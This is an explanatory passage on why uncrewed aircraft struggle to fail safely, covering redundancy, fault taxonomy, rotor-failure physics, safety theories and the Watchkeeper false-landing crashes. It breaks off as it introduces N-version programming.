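# Why safe failure is hard to engineer in complex autonomous machines: the case of uncrewed aircraft

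## What does it mean for an uncrewed aircraft to fail safely?

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, flies with no pilot aboard. The smallest common kind is the multirotor, which uses four or more propellers for lift, and the largest are military aircraft weighing several tonnes. People use drones to film, survey land, deliver parcels and watch battlefields, and several companies are developing air taxis that would carry passengers without a pilot.

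All uncrewed aircraft will sometimes break down. An aircraft fails safely if it then reaches a safe state, which is a condition it can maintain with an acceptably low risk to people. For nearly every aircraft, the only lasting safe state is on the ground with the motors stopped, in a place where it hurt nobody when it came down. The aircraft needs working equipment to reach that state, and the breakdown may have disabled that equipment.

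### How a drone stays in the air

A drone flies by repeating a loop many times a second, starting with sensor readings. An inertial measurement unit, a package of accelerometers and gyroscopes, measures acceleration and rotation. A satellite navigation receiver gives position, a barometer gives height from air pressure, and on winged aircraft an air-data probe measures airspeed. Some drones add lidar, which times laser pulses to find the distance to the ground or obstacles.

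None of these is good enough alone. Inertial readings arrive fast, but small errors in them pile up into large errors of position. Satellite fixes do not drift in that way, but they come less often and sometimes vanish. So software merges the readings into a state estimate, a running calculation of where the aircraft is and how it is moving. The usual method, according to ROS Aerial's *Safety and Management Systems*, a guide to open-source drone software, is an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the new state from the old one and the inertial readings, then corrects the prediction when another measurement comes in. For a single quantity such as height, the correction is:

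new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. If the predicted height is 50.0 m, the barometer reads 51.0 m and K is 0.2, the new estimate is 50.2 m.

The flight controller compares this estimate with the state the aircraft should be in and calculates commands to reduce the difference. On a multirotor, the commands usually only set motor speeds, while on a fixed-wing aircraft they also move control surfaces, the hinged parts of the wings and tail. The aircraft responds, the sensors measure the change, and the loop repeats.

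Mission software sits above the loop and sets its targets, such as the next point on a route. A radio link carries commands from an operator to the aircraft and sends data back. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes this layering in PX4 and ArduPilot, two of the most widely used open-source autopilots. The autopilot is always in some mode, such as landing or returning to the launch point. The mission software keeps its own set of states, which have to agree with the autopilot's mode.

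Uncrewed aircraft differ in how much they rely on a human. A person flies a remotely piloted aircraft over a radio link. An automatic aircraft follows a preset plan, which includes what to do when the battery runs low. In an autonomous aircraft, software works out how to respond to circumstances that nobody scripted, for instance by picking a landing site from a camera image.

These categories overlap, and an aircraft can move between them in a single flight. Even a remotely piloted multirotor depends on software for its balance, because a person could not adjust four motors fast enough. If the radio link drops, a remotely piloted aircraft immediately becomes an automatic one. Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, describe a 2010 incident in which a software glitch cut the connection between a 3,000-pound uncrewed helicopter and its US Navy pilots,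 and the helicopter flew on for 30 minutes.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. The standard account is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect or disturbance. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is a loss of function that others can observe.

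Suppose a multirotor that gets its height from a barometer is hovering at 50 m when a drop of water seals the barometer's port. The drop is the fault, but it has no effect at first because the trapped air has the pressure of 50 m and the aircraft is still at 50 m. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant.

Then the mission software commands a descent to 20 m. The accelerometers register the start of the descent, but the barometer still reads 50 m, and each correction pulls the height estimate back towards 50 m. This wrong estimate is the error, and it is not visible from outside. The flight controller calculates that the aircraft is still 30 m too high, so it keeps commanding a descent. The failure is the loss of height control, as the drone descends past 20 m and hits the ground.

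An error does not always cause a failure. If a downward-facing lidar took over the height measurement close to the ground, it would replace the bad estimate in time. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on which part of the machine is being considered, because one part's failure can become a fault for the next. The false reading is a failure of the barometer, but an external fault for the state estimator.

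### Why there is nowhere to stop

A train with a fault can brake to a halt, and a factory robot can stand still when it loses power. Designers of such machines can use springs to close the brakes when the power fails, so that the machine reaches its safe state even without power.

An aircraft in flight has potential energy as well as kinetic energy, and it will come down whether or not anything on board still works. Bringing it down slowly and in the right place requires lift, control and a usable state estimate. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology, writing in Aerospace Testing International in June 2026, note that an aircraft, unlike a car, cannot pull over at the roadside. The closest equivalent to a factory's emergency stop is cutting the motors, which makes a multirotor crash.

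The time and distance available after a loss of power depend on the aircraft. The figures below are simple estimates that assume a glide ratio (distance covered per metre of height lost) of 10 and a glide speed of 15 metres per second for the small aeroplane, and a ratio of 15 and a speed of 50 metres per second for the large one. The large aeroplane has roughly the take-off mass of an American MQ-9 Reaper.

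| Aircraft | Height | Time to the ground | Distance it can cover | Energy of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multirotor, 2.5 kg | 100 m | 5 to 6 seconds | Little beyond its own momentum and the wind | 2,450 joules |
| Small fixed-wing, 2.5 kg | 100 m | About 1 minute | 1 km | 2,450 joules |
| Large military fixed-wing, 4,700 kg | 5,000 m | About 25 minutes | 75 km | 230 million joules |

The multirotor is in the worst position because its propellers are its only source of lift. If a conventional helicopter's engine fails, its rotor can keep turning in the airflow and slow the descent, a technique called autorotation. But *Modelling, design and control of middle-size tilt-rotor quadrotor* (2024) points out that autorotation fails if the rotor jams. Wings give an aircraft more time before it reaches the ground, but only if the control surfaces still move and the computer still has power. The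 large aircraft has the most time, but it also does the most damage if it comes down in the wrong place.

Whether an uncrewed aircraft fails safely can depend more on what is below it than on anything on board. During the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, almost 90 of the about 1,000 drones in a display fell out of the sky, which early accounts attributed to radio interference. They came down in Darling Harbour, and nobody was injured.

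### Four ways to fail, and what they cost

In the basic sense of the term, a fail-safe machine gives up its task after a fault and goes to a state in which it does little harm. This is the simplest approach. It needs a way to detect faults and a fallback action, which is a pre-planned response such as hovering, flying home, landing or cutting the motors. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) ranks such actions by how much of the aircraft still works, with a parachute as the last resort.

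Crewed aviation uses the same word for something much more demanding. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, assumes that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and requires that no such failure be catastrophic. For an airliner, this usually means that the aircraft must keep flying rather than stop. Manufacturers of drone equipment use the term differently. *Safety In UAM, Fail-Safe vs Fail-Operational* (2022), from the autopilot maker Embention, counts both a parachute landing and a return home with reduced performance as fail-safe, so a buyer who reads "fail-safe" on a data sheet can't tell which of these the aircraft will do.

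The term "fail-passive" comes from automatic landing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* defines a fail-passive system as one whose failure causes no significant deviation in the aircraft's flight path or attitude. When the system fails, a pilot takes over. Failing this way requires duplicate equipment. The FAA's sample manual for one fail-passive aeroplane lists two autopilot channels, two air-data computers, two inertial units, two hydraulic systems and two sources of electrical power. An uncrewed aircraft can carry the same hardware, but it has no pilot on board to take over. A remote operator can do so only if the link is working and there is enough time.

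Computer engineers also use "fail-passive" for a system whose output freezes at a constant value. This can be a tidy way for a computer network to fail, but it is a bad way for a throttle to fail. Afman and colleagues describe a quadcopter at Georgia Tech whose flight log showed a constant throttle input that the pilot had not given. The aircraft shot upwards and drifted about 100 yards before its battery ran down and it dropped into an empty field.

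An aircraft in degraded operation keeps some of its abilities and loses others. Take, for example, a quadrotor (a multirotor with four rotors) that loses one rotor. Each rotor twists the body in the direction opposite to its own spin, so designers cancel the twist by having two rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, with rotors that turn the same way at opposite corners. When one rotor stops, the aircraft tips towards that corner. The controller can level it by slowing the rotor at the opposite corner, but the other two rotors turn the same way, so nothing cancels their twist. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes the result as a fast, uncontrollable spin with severe vibration.

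Two rotors now carry the weight that four carried before, so each must double its thrust. Thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so each must spin about 1.4 times as fast. Power grows roughly with the cube of rotor speed, so each rotor draws about 2.8 times its former power, and the two together draw about 1.4 times what all four did. A quadrotor can survive this way only if each remaining motor can deliver at least 2.8 times its former power, and the aircraft must carry the extra weight of these stronger motors on every flight, even when nothing has failed.

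*SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) concludes that a quadcopter with only three working rotors can't be fully controlled, but can make a controlled descent with some steering. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) prove that under certain assumptions a quadrotor with a dead rotor can stay on its planned path. They have tested the method only in simulation, so how it copes with gusts and worn motors is unknown.

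A fail-operational aircraft keeps the affected function running after a fault, at least long enough to end the flight. This is the most demanding option, as *Battery-Electric Powertrain System Design for the HorizonUAM Multirotor Air Taxi Concept* (Jäger, Bertram and colleagues, 2023) illustrates for a passenger multirotor. European rules for air taxis over cities require less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause one. An earlier analysis cited in the paper put the failure rate of a quadcopter's propulsion at 7.97 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about once in 1,250 hours. Another study found that a design would need at least eight rotors to comply.

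Jäger and colleagues met the target on paper by adding two pushing propellers and many protective measures, but they left the problem of the resulting weight for later work. Weight was already a problem before these additions, because they report that in a quadcopter steered by rotor speed, motors that respond quickly enough for good handling are twice as heavy as motors sized only for the power the flight needs. These are design calculations, and no fleet has yet flown enough hours to check them.

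Redundancy also raises the price of small drones. When Afman and colleagues wrote their paper, a triple-redundant autopilot for professional drones cost over $6,000, while a hobby-grade board with some duplicated sensors cost $200.

### Who or what the design protects

In a crewed aircraft, saving the machine and saving the people are nearly the same job. The FAA accordingly treats any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless its other guidance provides otherwise. With no one aboard, a designer may want to protect people on the ground, people in other aircraft, or the drone and its cargo, and an action that protects one can harm another. If a drone loses its control link at the edge of a town, flying home may save it but take it over houses. Climbing clear of the rooftops puts it in airspace that other aircraft use, and descending at once clears that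 airspace but brings the drone down on whatever is below.

Afman and colleagues argue that saving the aircraft should be the lowest priority. They write that crewed aviation aims to be crash-free, but that drones should be "safe-to-crash", meaning that an accident is tolerable if it hurts nobody. How to achieve this depends on where the drone flies. Over a crowd, it might need wings so that it can glide clear, while over empty fields it might need a kill switch so that it can't fly off towards a school if it loses contact.

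The idea is attractive because a crash needs much less equipment than continued flight, but it leaves little margin for safety. Afman and colleagues cite a French limit of 69 joules on impact energy. A 2.5 kg drone reaches that energy at 7.4 metres per second, after falling less than three metres. Even if air resistance held its speed to 20 metres per second, it would land with 500 joules. A broken propeller or strut can also pierce skin at low energy.

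A safe-to-crash drone therefore needs something to slow it down. A parachute can do that, but it needs height to open and then drifts with the wind. Afman and colleagues instead propose a small servo-driven blade on each arm that cuts the spinning propellers shorter. The shortened propellers cannot hold the aircraft up even at full throttle, but they still allow some steering on the way down. When they published, the design was a proof of concept and a prototype was still being tested.

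None of this works well for larger aircraft. To stay within 69 joules, a 4,700 kg aircraft would have to touch down at 17 centimetres per second, which is slower than any parachute could lower it. An aircraft of that size can crash safely only in an empty place, and it has to keep flying under control to get there. An uncrewed air taxi can't crash safely even there, because it carries passengers.

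## Why do these machines fail when no part has broken?

Some uncrewed aircraft crash even though every part that mattered was working. The fault then lies in a requirement (the written statement of what equipment must do) or in how working parts affect one another. Inspecting the wreckage won't reveal this kind of fault, and neither will testing each part against its specification, because every part will pass.

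Two Watchkeepers, surveillance aircraft that Thales UK makes for the British Army, crashed like this in just over a year. The fullest account is the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), in which a military panel compared the flight data with extracts from the software specification.

### How Watchkeeper's software registers a landing

A Watchkeeper has a wingspan of 11 m, weighs up to 500 kg, and takes off and lands automatically. The crew on the ground sends commands such as "land", and a computer on board moves the control surfaces. The aircraft has no wheel brakes. A cable across the runway stops it, and it steers with its nose wheel until it reaches the cable. After touchdown, the computer moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down and press that wheel onto the runway. The same movement in the air would put the aircraft into a dive, so the computer must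 reliably detect when the aircraft has landed.

A Watchkeeper prototype had a mechanical switch on the main wheels to detect touchdown. Switches of that type had sometimes failed on an earlier aircraft, the Hermes 450, and could be damaged by the rough airstrips Watchkeeper had to use. Thales replaced the switch with software that infers a touchdown from the aircraft's motion. A separate switch on the nose leg still kept the radar and the targeting laser off while the aircraft was on the ground, but the landing software did not use it.

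In a normal landing, the Defence Safety Authority explains, the steps are these:

1. At the connect point, where the final approach begins, two laser altimeters switch on.
2. At a height of 7 m the aircraft starts to flare, which means that it flattens its descent.
3. When the altimeters have read less than 1 m for a tenth of a second, the software opens a short window of time in which it can register a touchdown.
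4. Within the window, the software subtracts the pitch rate from a measure of the jolt. A result above 7 for a tenth of a second counts as a ground touch.
5. If the aircraft then becomes lighter than in steady flight, the software registers a bounce. The next jolt of about 1 metre per second squared ends the bounce and sets the state to "on ground".
6. Once the flare has started and the state is "on ground", the tail pushes the nose down.

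If the landing has not reached its rolling stage within 2.8 seconds of the first low altimeter reading, the software aborts it and the aircraft climbs away.

The weak point is the test for a ground touch, which subtracts the pitch rate from the jolt. The jolt, in metres per second squared, is positive when the wheels hit the runway and negative when the aircraft becomes lighter. The pitch rate, in degrees per second, is negative when the nose is dropping. A landing with a jolt of 3 and a pitch rate of −5 gives 3 − (−5) = 8, which passes. But an aircraft that noses over sharply in mid-air can also pass. It becomes lighter, so the jolt might be −4, but a pitch rate of −12 gives −4 − (−12) = 8 again. The designers relied on the window to exclude such cases, since it should open only when the aircraft is just above the runway.

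### The first false landing

Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* describes the crash of Watchkeeper WK031 at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. A civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems, Watchkeeper's manufacturer in Britain, was landing the aircraft. The software registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still on its final approach and pitched it into the ground.

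The window for detecting a ground touch had opened at 20 m instead of 1 m. The specification called for this when the crew had selected "master override", which makes the aircraft land regardless of automatic aborts, and the computer had rejected the altimeter readings. Without the altimeters, the computer might have to rely on satellite height, which can be some metres out, so a 1 m window might open too late or not at all. On this flight the altimeters had given false readings, apparently because the wet runway reflected the laser light. With the window already open, a gust moved the aircraft enough to pass the test for a ground touch.

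In February 2015 the inquiry into this crash led to formal safety advice about the software. According to the Defence Safety Authority, the Ministry of Defence team responsible for Watchkeeper treated the problem as one of capability rather than safety, because it thought that any further crash would probably also be on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and that the same weather was unlikely to recur. Thales suggested changing the altimeters, removing or altering the touchdown test when master override was on, or fitting a physical switch. The team waited for the inquiry's full report, while Thales waited for instructions from the team. The Army had resumed flying in March. The *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) came out in August 2016, nine months after the second crash.

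### The second false landing

On 2 November 2015 an Army crew was bringing WK006 back to Boscombe Down in fog, with the cloud base below 100 feet. The ground radar that normally guides the landing was out of order and two temperature sensors had failed, but the panel did not count either fault as a cause. The aircraft could land by satellite navigation, and both laser altimeters worked.

The connect point was about 110 m above the ground, too high for the altimeters to measure a true height. Their useful range was 1 to 30 m according to the aircraft's technical manual, and 1 to 50 m according to their manufacturer. But they could pick up reflections from cloud just beneath the aircraft. On the first approach they read 0.53 m and 0.85 m, and the window opened. The software detected no touchdown and aborted the landing after 2.8 seconds.

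On the second approach they read 0.25 m and 0.78 m. This time the aircraft was above its glide path at the connect point and dipped its nose sharply to get back to it. The software registered a ground touch and then a bounce. The time limit ran out before the bounce ended, so the aircraft again climbed away safely. The crew's screens showed "land status timeout" after both attempts. The crew then selected master override and tried a third time.

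| Seconds after the connect point | True height | Event on the third approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 m | Altimeters read 0.34 m and 0.94 m, and the window opens |
| 1.2 | Over 99 m | The nose drops, and the software registers a ground touch and then a bounce |
| 2.8 | Over 99 m | The time limit expires, but master override prevents the abort |
| 3.5 | 99 m | The bounce ends, and the software sets the state to "on ground" |
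| 39.5 | 41 m | Altimeters read 0.58 m and 1.61 m, and the software rejects both |
| 60.3 | 7 m | The flare begins, and the software moves on to ground contact within 0.05 seconds |
| 60.6 | Under 7 m | The tail starts to push the nose down |
| 62.0 | 0 m | The aircraft hits the runway 35 degrees nose down |

Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

Master override had removed three protections, each of which would have stopped the approach. The first was the 2.8-second limit, which on the third approach expired 0.7 seconds before the false state became permanent. The second was an abort if the altimeters disagreed with each other or with the satellite height. The third was an abort for flying too close to the ground, which the false readings would have triggered at the connect point. The crew had already disabled this third protection with a separate override before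 the first approach, following the procedure for low cloud on their reference cards. Only the operator could still have aborted the approach.

At 41 m the computer detected that the altimeter readings were wrong and stopped using them, but it kept the "on ground" state that those readings had made possible. The landing logic had no rule for cancelling a state when the computer discarded the data behind it.

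The software did what its specification required. The panel found that the aircraft had met the stated conditions for every transition, yet it still named "flawed" software logic as a cause of the crash. The fault was a requirement that let the altimeters open the window when the aircraft was far beyond their range, without checking their readings against barometric or satellite height. This fault led to an error, the "on ground" state, which caused the failure, the dive. Amazon's delivery drones later failed in a similar way when false height readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors in flight.

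### Perrow and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see, often because one part serves several functions. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little room to pause or improvise.

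A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to sort out a problem before it spreads. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that small failures there would sooner or later combine faster than anyone could make sense of them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen often.

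Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate, while operators of a tightly coupled one need to carry out drilled responses immediately, and he saw no way for an organisation to demand both. Adding safety devices can also make the problem worse, because each one adds new interactions.

Watchkeeper fits the first half of this argument well. Its laser altimeters corrected the satellite height, warned of the ground and opened the touchdown window, so one false reading affected several functions. The screens briefly showed a bounce message while the aircraft was about 100 m up, and the crew had little means of knowing what it implied. Even the panel, which could read the full specification only under the companies' supervision, never understood the logic well enough to say whether a false landing could happen in other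 ways. Janes reported that, after two more Watchkeeper crashes in 2017 (WK042 and WK043), a former head of the safety authority criticised Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works".

The case fits tight coupling less well. For almost 57 seconds between the false "on ground" state and the start of the flare, the crew could have pressed the abort key, which would have reset the state to "in air" and sent the aircraft around for another approach, but they had no reason to think they should. Only the last 1.7 seconds were too short for a person to act.

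Critics object that Perrow's theory is hard to test. He placed industries on his chart by judgement, without a measure of complexity or coupling, and after an accident almost any system can look complex. No number of safe years can disprove the claim that an accident will happen eventually. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a small class of accidents, and that ordinary management failures explain many of them better, including Three Mile Island itself.

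Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different objection. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a nuclear power plant, and found that people ran these dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. The staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. In busy periods, whoever knew most about a problem took charge, regardless of rank. This is close to the combination of central discipline and local freedom that Perrow thought impossible.

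Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied to the Berkeley researchers in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined the record of American nuclear weapons, which had also seemed to show that careful organisation worked, and found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm system at another airfield was wrongly wired, so pilots there ran to nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. Sagan concluded that a good safety record can owe much to luck, and that organisations have reasons to play down how close they came to disaster. His cases don't settle the matter, because none ended in a nuclear explosion and the Berkeley researchers could credit the precautions for that.

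The Watchkeeper accidents partly support each side. The Army unit flying WK006 was far from the Berkeley model. Its flying supervisor was not qualified on the aircraft, and the authorising officer had no Watchkeeper training specific to his role. The aircraft took off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five, so the crew could have waited or asked for advice before using master override. A better organisation might well have saved WK006. It is harder to say the same of WK031, which a crew from the manufacturer, Thales, was flying. Since 2013, Thales had restricted landings at West Wales when there was cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the Army's operators or the ministry's airworthiness authority. The restriction guarded against one cause of false landings, but a different cause led to WK031's crash.

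Perrow's theory is useful as a source of questions about a design, such as how many functions depend on one reading and whether the crew can see the state that the software is acting on. It can't be used to predict how often a given drone will crash.

### Leveson and the missing constraint

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that interactions cause accidents but disagrees that designers must accept those accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a computer, a pilot or a regulator, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. To act safely, it needs an accurate model of the process. Many accidents happen because the model is wrong and the controller takes an action that would be right in a different situation.

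Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but the specification may require something dangerous. Watchkeeper's computer was reliable in this sense. Its model contained one false item, "on ground", and the computer gave the correct command for an aircraft on the ground.

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the losses the designers want to prevent. The analysts draw every controller and its feedback, then ask how each command could be unsafe. She distinguishes four ways, shown below for Watchkeeper's command to pitch down after touchdown. Apart from the two crashes, the consequences are inferred from how the aircraft lands.

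| How the command is unsafe | What it could do to a Watchkeeper |
|---|---|
| The computer does not give it | The aircraft rolls with too little weight on the nose wheel, steers badly and may leave the runway before it reaches the cable |
| The computer gives it when it is unsafe | The aircraft is still flying and dives into the runway, as WK031 and WK006 did |
| The computer gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | During a bounce, the nose wheel hits the runway first. Before the aircraft has turned to line up with the runway, it lands askew. If the command comes late, the aircraft may already be drifting |
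| The computer stops it too soon or applies it too long | The nose wheel loses its grip before the cable stops the aircraft. If the landing aborts and the command continues, it holds the nose down while the aircraft tries to climb |

The analysts turn each entry into a constraint. The second row, for example, becomes "the tail must not push the nose down unless the wheels are on the runway". They then ask what could make the computer break that constraint, which leads them to the "on ground" state and from there to the altimeters and the touchdown test.

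The table also shows why a simple correction can backfire. If the software accepts a touchdown only when satellite height is below 1 m, an error of a few metres in that height could make it miss a real landing, leaving the nose wheel without grip. Accepting touchdowns from 20 m down avoids that problem but allows gusts to trigger false detections. A switch on the wheels would not depend on height, but it could break on a rough strip and give a false signal. Designers therefore have to weigh one unsafe action against another, and a requirement that covers only one row of the table is incomplete.

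Analysts could probably have found the Watchkeeper problem behind the WK006 crash this way beforehand, although every method looks good in hindsight. The panel expected a connect point to lie above the altimeters' effective range. Anyone who traced the "on ground" state back to its inputs could therefore have noticed, without thinking of fog, that the software was using the altimeters at heights where they were unlikely to give a true reading. The vulnerability to gusts that brought down WK031 would have been harder to find, because the analyst would have had to compare the touchdown formula with how the aircraft moves in rough air. The method also gives no probabilities, so a designer can't use it to decide which of a hundred possible unsafe actions to address first.

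Leveson applies the same reasoning to organisations. Here the missing feedback was Thales's rule about cloud, which never reached the people who set the Army's formal operating limits. Those limits therefore did not cover cloud or visibility during landing, and the technical manual described the aircraft as "all-weather". The WK006 crew had checked the limits before take-off and complied with them.

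### The loss of a YFQ-42A

A software miscalculation may also have destroyed a much more advanced aircraft, though the evidence is limited. The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet fighter that the American company General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force. One crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, and flights resumed on 21 May. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, an error the company corrected by changing the software.

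The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026) in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the standard General Atomics autopilot had made close to 700,000 flights, on aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. The fighter needed a new autopilot, which had made only about 43 flights by the time of the interview. It uses non-linear inversion, a technique in which the software uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the desired motion to the control movements that should produce it.

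Such an autopilot depends heavily on the values in its model. In level flight, an aircraft with a mass of 4,000 kg (a round number, not the YFQ-42A's) needs lift equal to its weight, about 39,000 newtons. If the centre of gravity is 5 cm from where the software places it, the lift adds a turning moment of about 2,000 newton metres that the model leaves out. Sensor feedback can correct some of this, but just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

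General Atomics has not said publicly whether the software received a wrong fuel quantity, used a wrong formula or switched between values at a bad moment. It also has not said how large the miscalculation was, how the aircraft moved before it crashed, or whether any other part of the system could have detected the problem. The cause may have been a mistaken requirement, as on Watchkeeper, or a programming mistake that kept the software from meeting a correct requirement. These need different remedies, because testing against the specification can catch a programming mistake but will pass a program that correctly implements a bad requirement.

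### Too many combinations to test

Testing whole landings, instead of parts, should reveal bad interactions, but the number of cases makes this difficult. The Defence Safety Authority lists 20 conditions under which Watchkeeper's software would abort a landing, including an engine failure, a lost radio connection and a failed altimeter. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. At one minute per simulated landing, a single simulator would have to run continuously for almost two years to test them all.

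Testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions instead of every possible combination. Twenty yes-or-no conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible pairs of values, which makes 760 to cover. Each landing covers 190 of these, and eight well-chosen landings cover them all. This is far fewer landings than testing every combination would take, and the compromise is reasonable. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that a single condition or a pair triggered most of the failures they examined in several kinds of software, and that no failure required more than six conditions.

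But pairs would not have been enough for WK006. Its false landing needed cloud beneath the aircraft at the connect point, a sharp drop of the nose straight afterwards, and master override. Four test landings cover every pair of values for these three conditions:

| Test landing | Cloud | Nose drops sharply | Master override | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Normal landing |
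| B | Yes | Yes | No | The software aborts after 2.8 seconds |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | The software registers no touchdown at height, and the aircraft lands if the air is calm |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | The window stays shut until the aircraft is near the runway, and it lands |

No test in the table ends in a crash, and none combines all three conditions. Landing B corresponds to the Army crew's second approach, and adding master override to Landing B gives the third approach.

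Testers can cover every combination of values for any three conditions, but 20 conditions yield 9,120 such combinations, and some failures need four or more conditions. Yes/no conditions also leave out timing. The nose of WK006 dropped about a second after the window opened, and a drop before the connect point would have registered nothing. Most importantly, testers have to list the right conditions. Cloud below the aircraft is not one of Watchkeeper's 20 abort conditions, so a test plan built from that list could have run all 1,048,576 cases in clear air.

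## Why do backups fail together?

No test programme can cover every combination of conditions, so designers also have to prepare for faults they did not find. They usually rely on redundancy, which means carrying more equipment than the flight needs so that the aircraft can still fly if some of it fails. Redundancy works well against parts that wear out or break at random times, but much less well against a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw disables both the part and its spare. For example, both of Watchkeeper WK006's laser altimeters gave false readings on its last flight, probably because of the same cloud.

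### How two-out-of-three voting works

Two sensors that measure the same thing can reveal that one is faulty, but not which one. If one barometer reads 50 m and another reads 62 m, the flight controller has no basis for choosing between them. A third barometer usually makes it possible to identify the faulty one. If the three read 49.8, 50.1 and 62.0 m, the first two agree to within ordinary measurement error, and the software can ignore the 62.0 m reading.

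Real readings almost never match exactly, so many designs take the middle one, here 50.1 m. However wrong one reading is, the middle value always lies between the two good ones or equals one of them. For a yes-or-no signal such as "landed", the software takes the majority value. Engineers call each complete set of sensor, wiring and computer a channel, and the part that compares the channels a voter. If the voter itself fails, having three working channels doesn't help, so designers keep it as simple as they can.

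Voting also works only if the majority is right. In November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in nearly the same position. These sensors are small vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. According to German accident investigators, the flight computers used the readings from the two frozen vanes and rejected the third, which was correct. The computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

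### What a shared failure does to the numbers

Suppose each channel fails with probability 0.001 per flight, or 1,000 times in a million flights. Two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two channels fail. If the channels are independent, so that one failure makes another no more likely, any pair fails together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, which is one in a million. There are three pairs, so voting fails about 3 times in a million flights. (The exact probability is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the probability that one channel fails.) Triplication appears to make the system about 333 times less likely to fail than a single channel.

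Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from something that hits all three at once, such as a power surge or icing. These shared failures occur with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, and voting doesn't protect against them. The remaining 95% are independent and add 3 × 0.00095², or about 2.7 in a million. The total is about 53 in a million, so the gain falls from 333 to 19.

| Share of failures that hit all three channels | Voting failures per million flights | Gain over one channel |
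|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 333 |
| 1% | 12.9 | 77 |
| 5% | 52.7 | 19 |
| 10% | 102.4 | 9.8 |

Adding more channels barely reduces the total number of failures. With five channels and a three-out-of-five vote, independent failures almost disappear, but the 50 shared ones remain, so the total falls only from 53 to 50. Halving the shared portion from 5% to 2.5% with three channels brings the total down to 28. When weight is limited, a designer should therefore usually make the channels different from one another before adding a fourth.

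Shared failures matter most when the safety target is strict, as it is for European air taxis, which are limited to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A triplicated system with fully independent channels could meet that limit even if each channel failed about once in 55,000 hours. If 5% of each channel's failures were shared with the others, each channel could fail only about once in 50 million hours.

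Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared portion. The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement from drones. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, designers score features such as the physical separation of channels to get a beta between 0.5% and 10%. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a study for the FAA, notes that data on drone hazards and accidents is scarce, so a measured beta for drones would be hard to find.

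The model is also meant for hardware. Programs don't wear out, and if three channels run the same program, any mistake in it is in all three. The shared portion of such faults is close to 100%, provided the channels receive similar inputs.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1970s, Algirdas Avižienis began developing a remedy called N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles. Separate teams write programs from the same specification without consulting one another, and the machine chooses among their outputs by vote. Advocates hoped that different people would make different mistakes. If those mistakes were also statistically independent, three mediocre programs could together form a highly reliable system.

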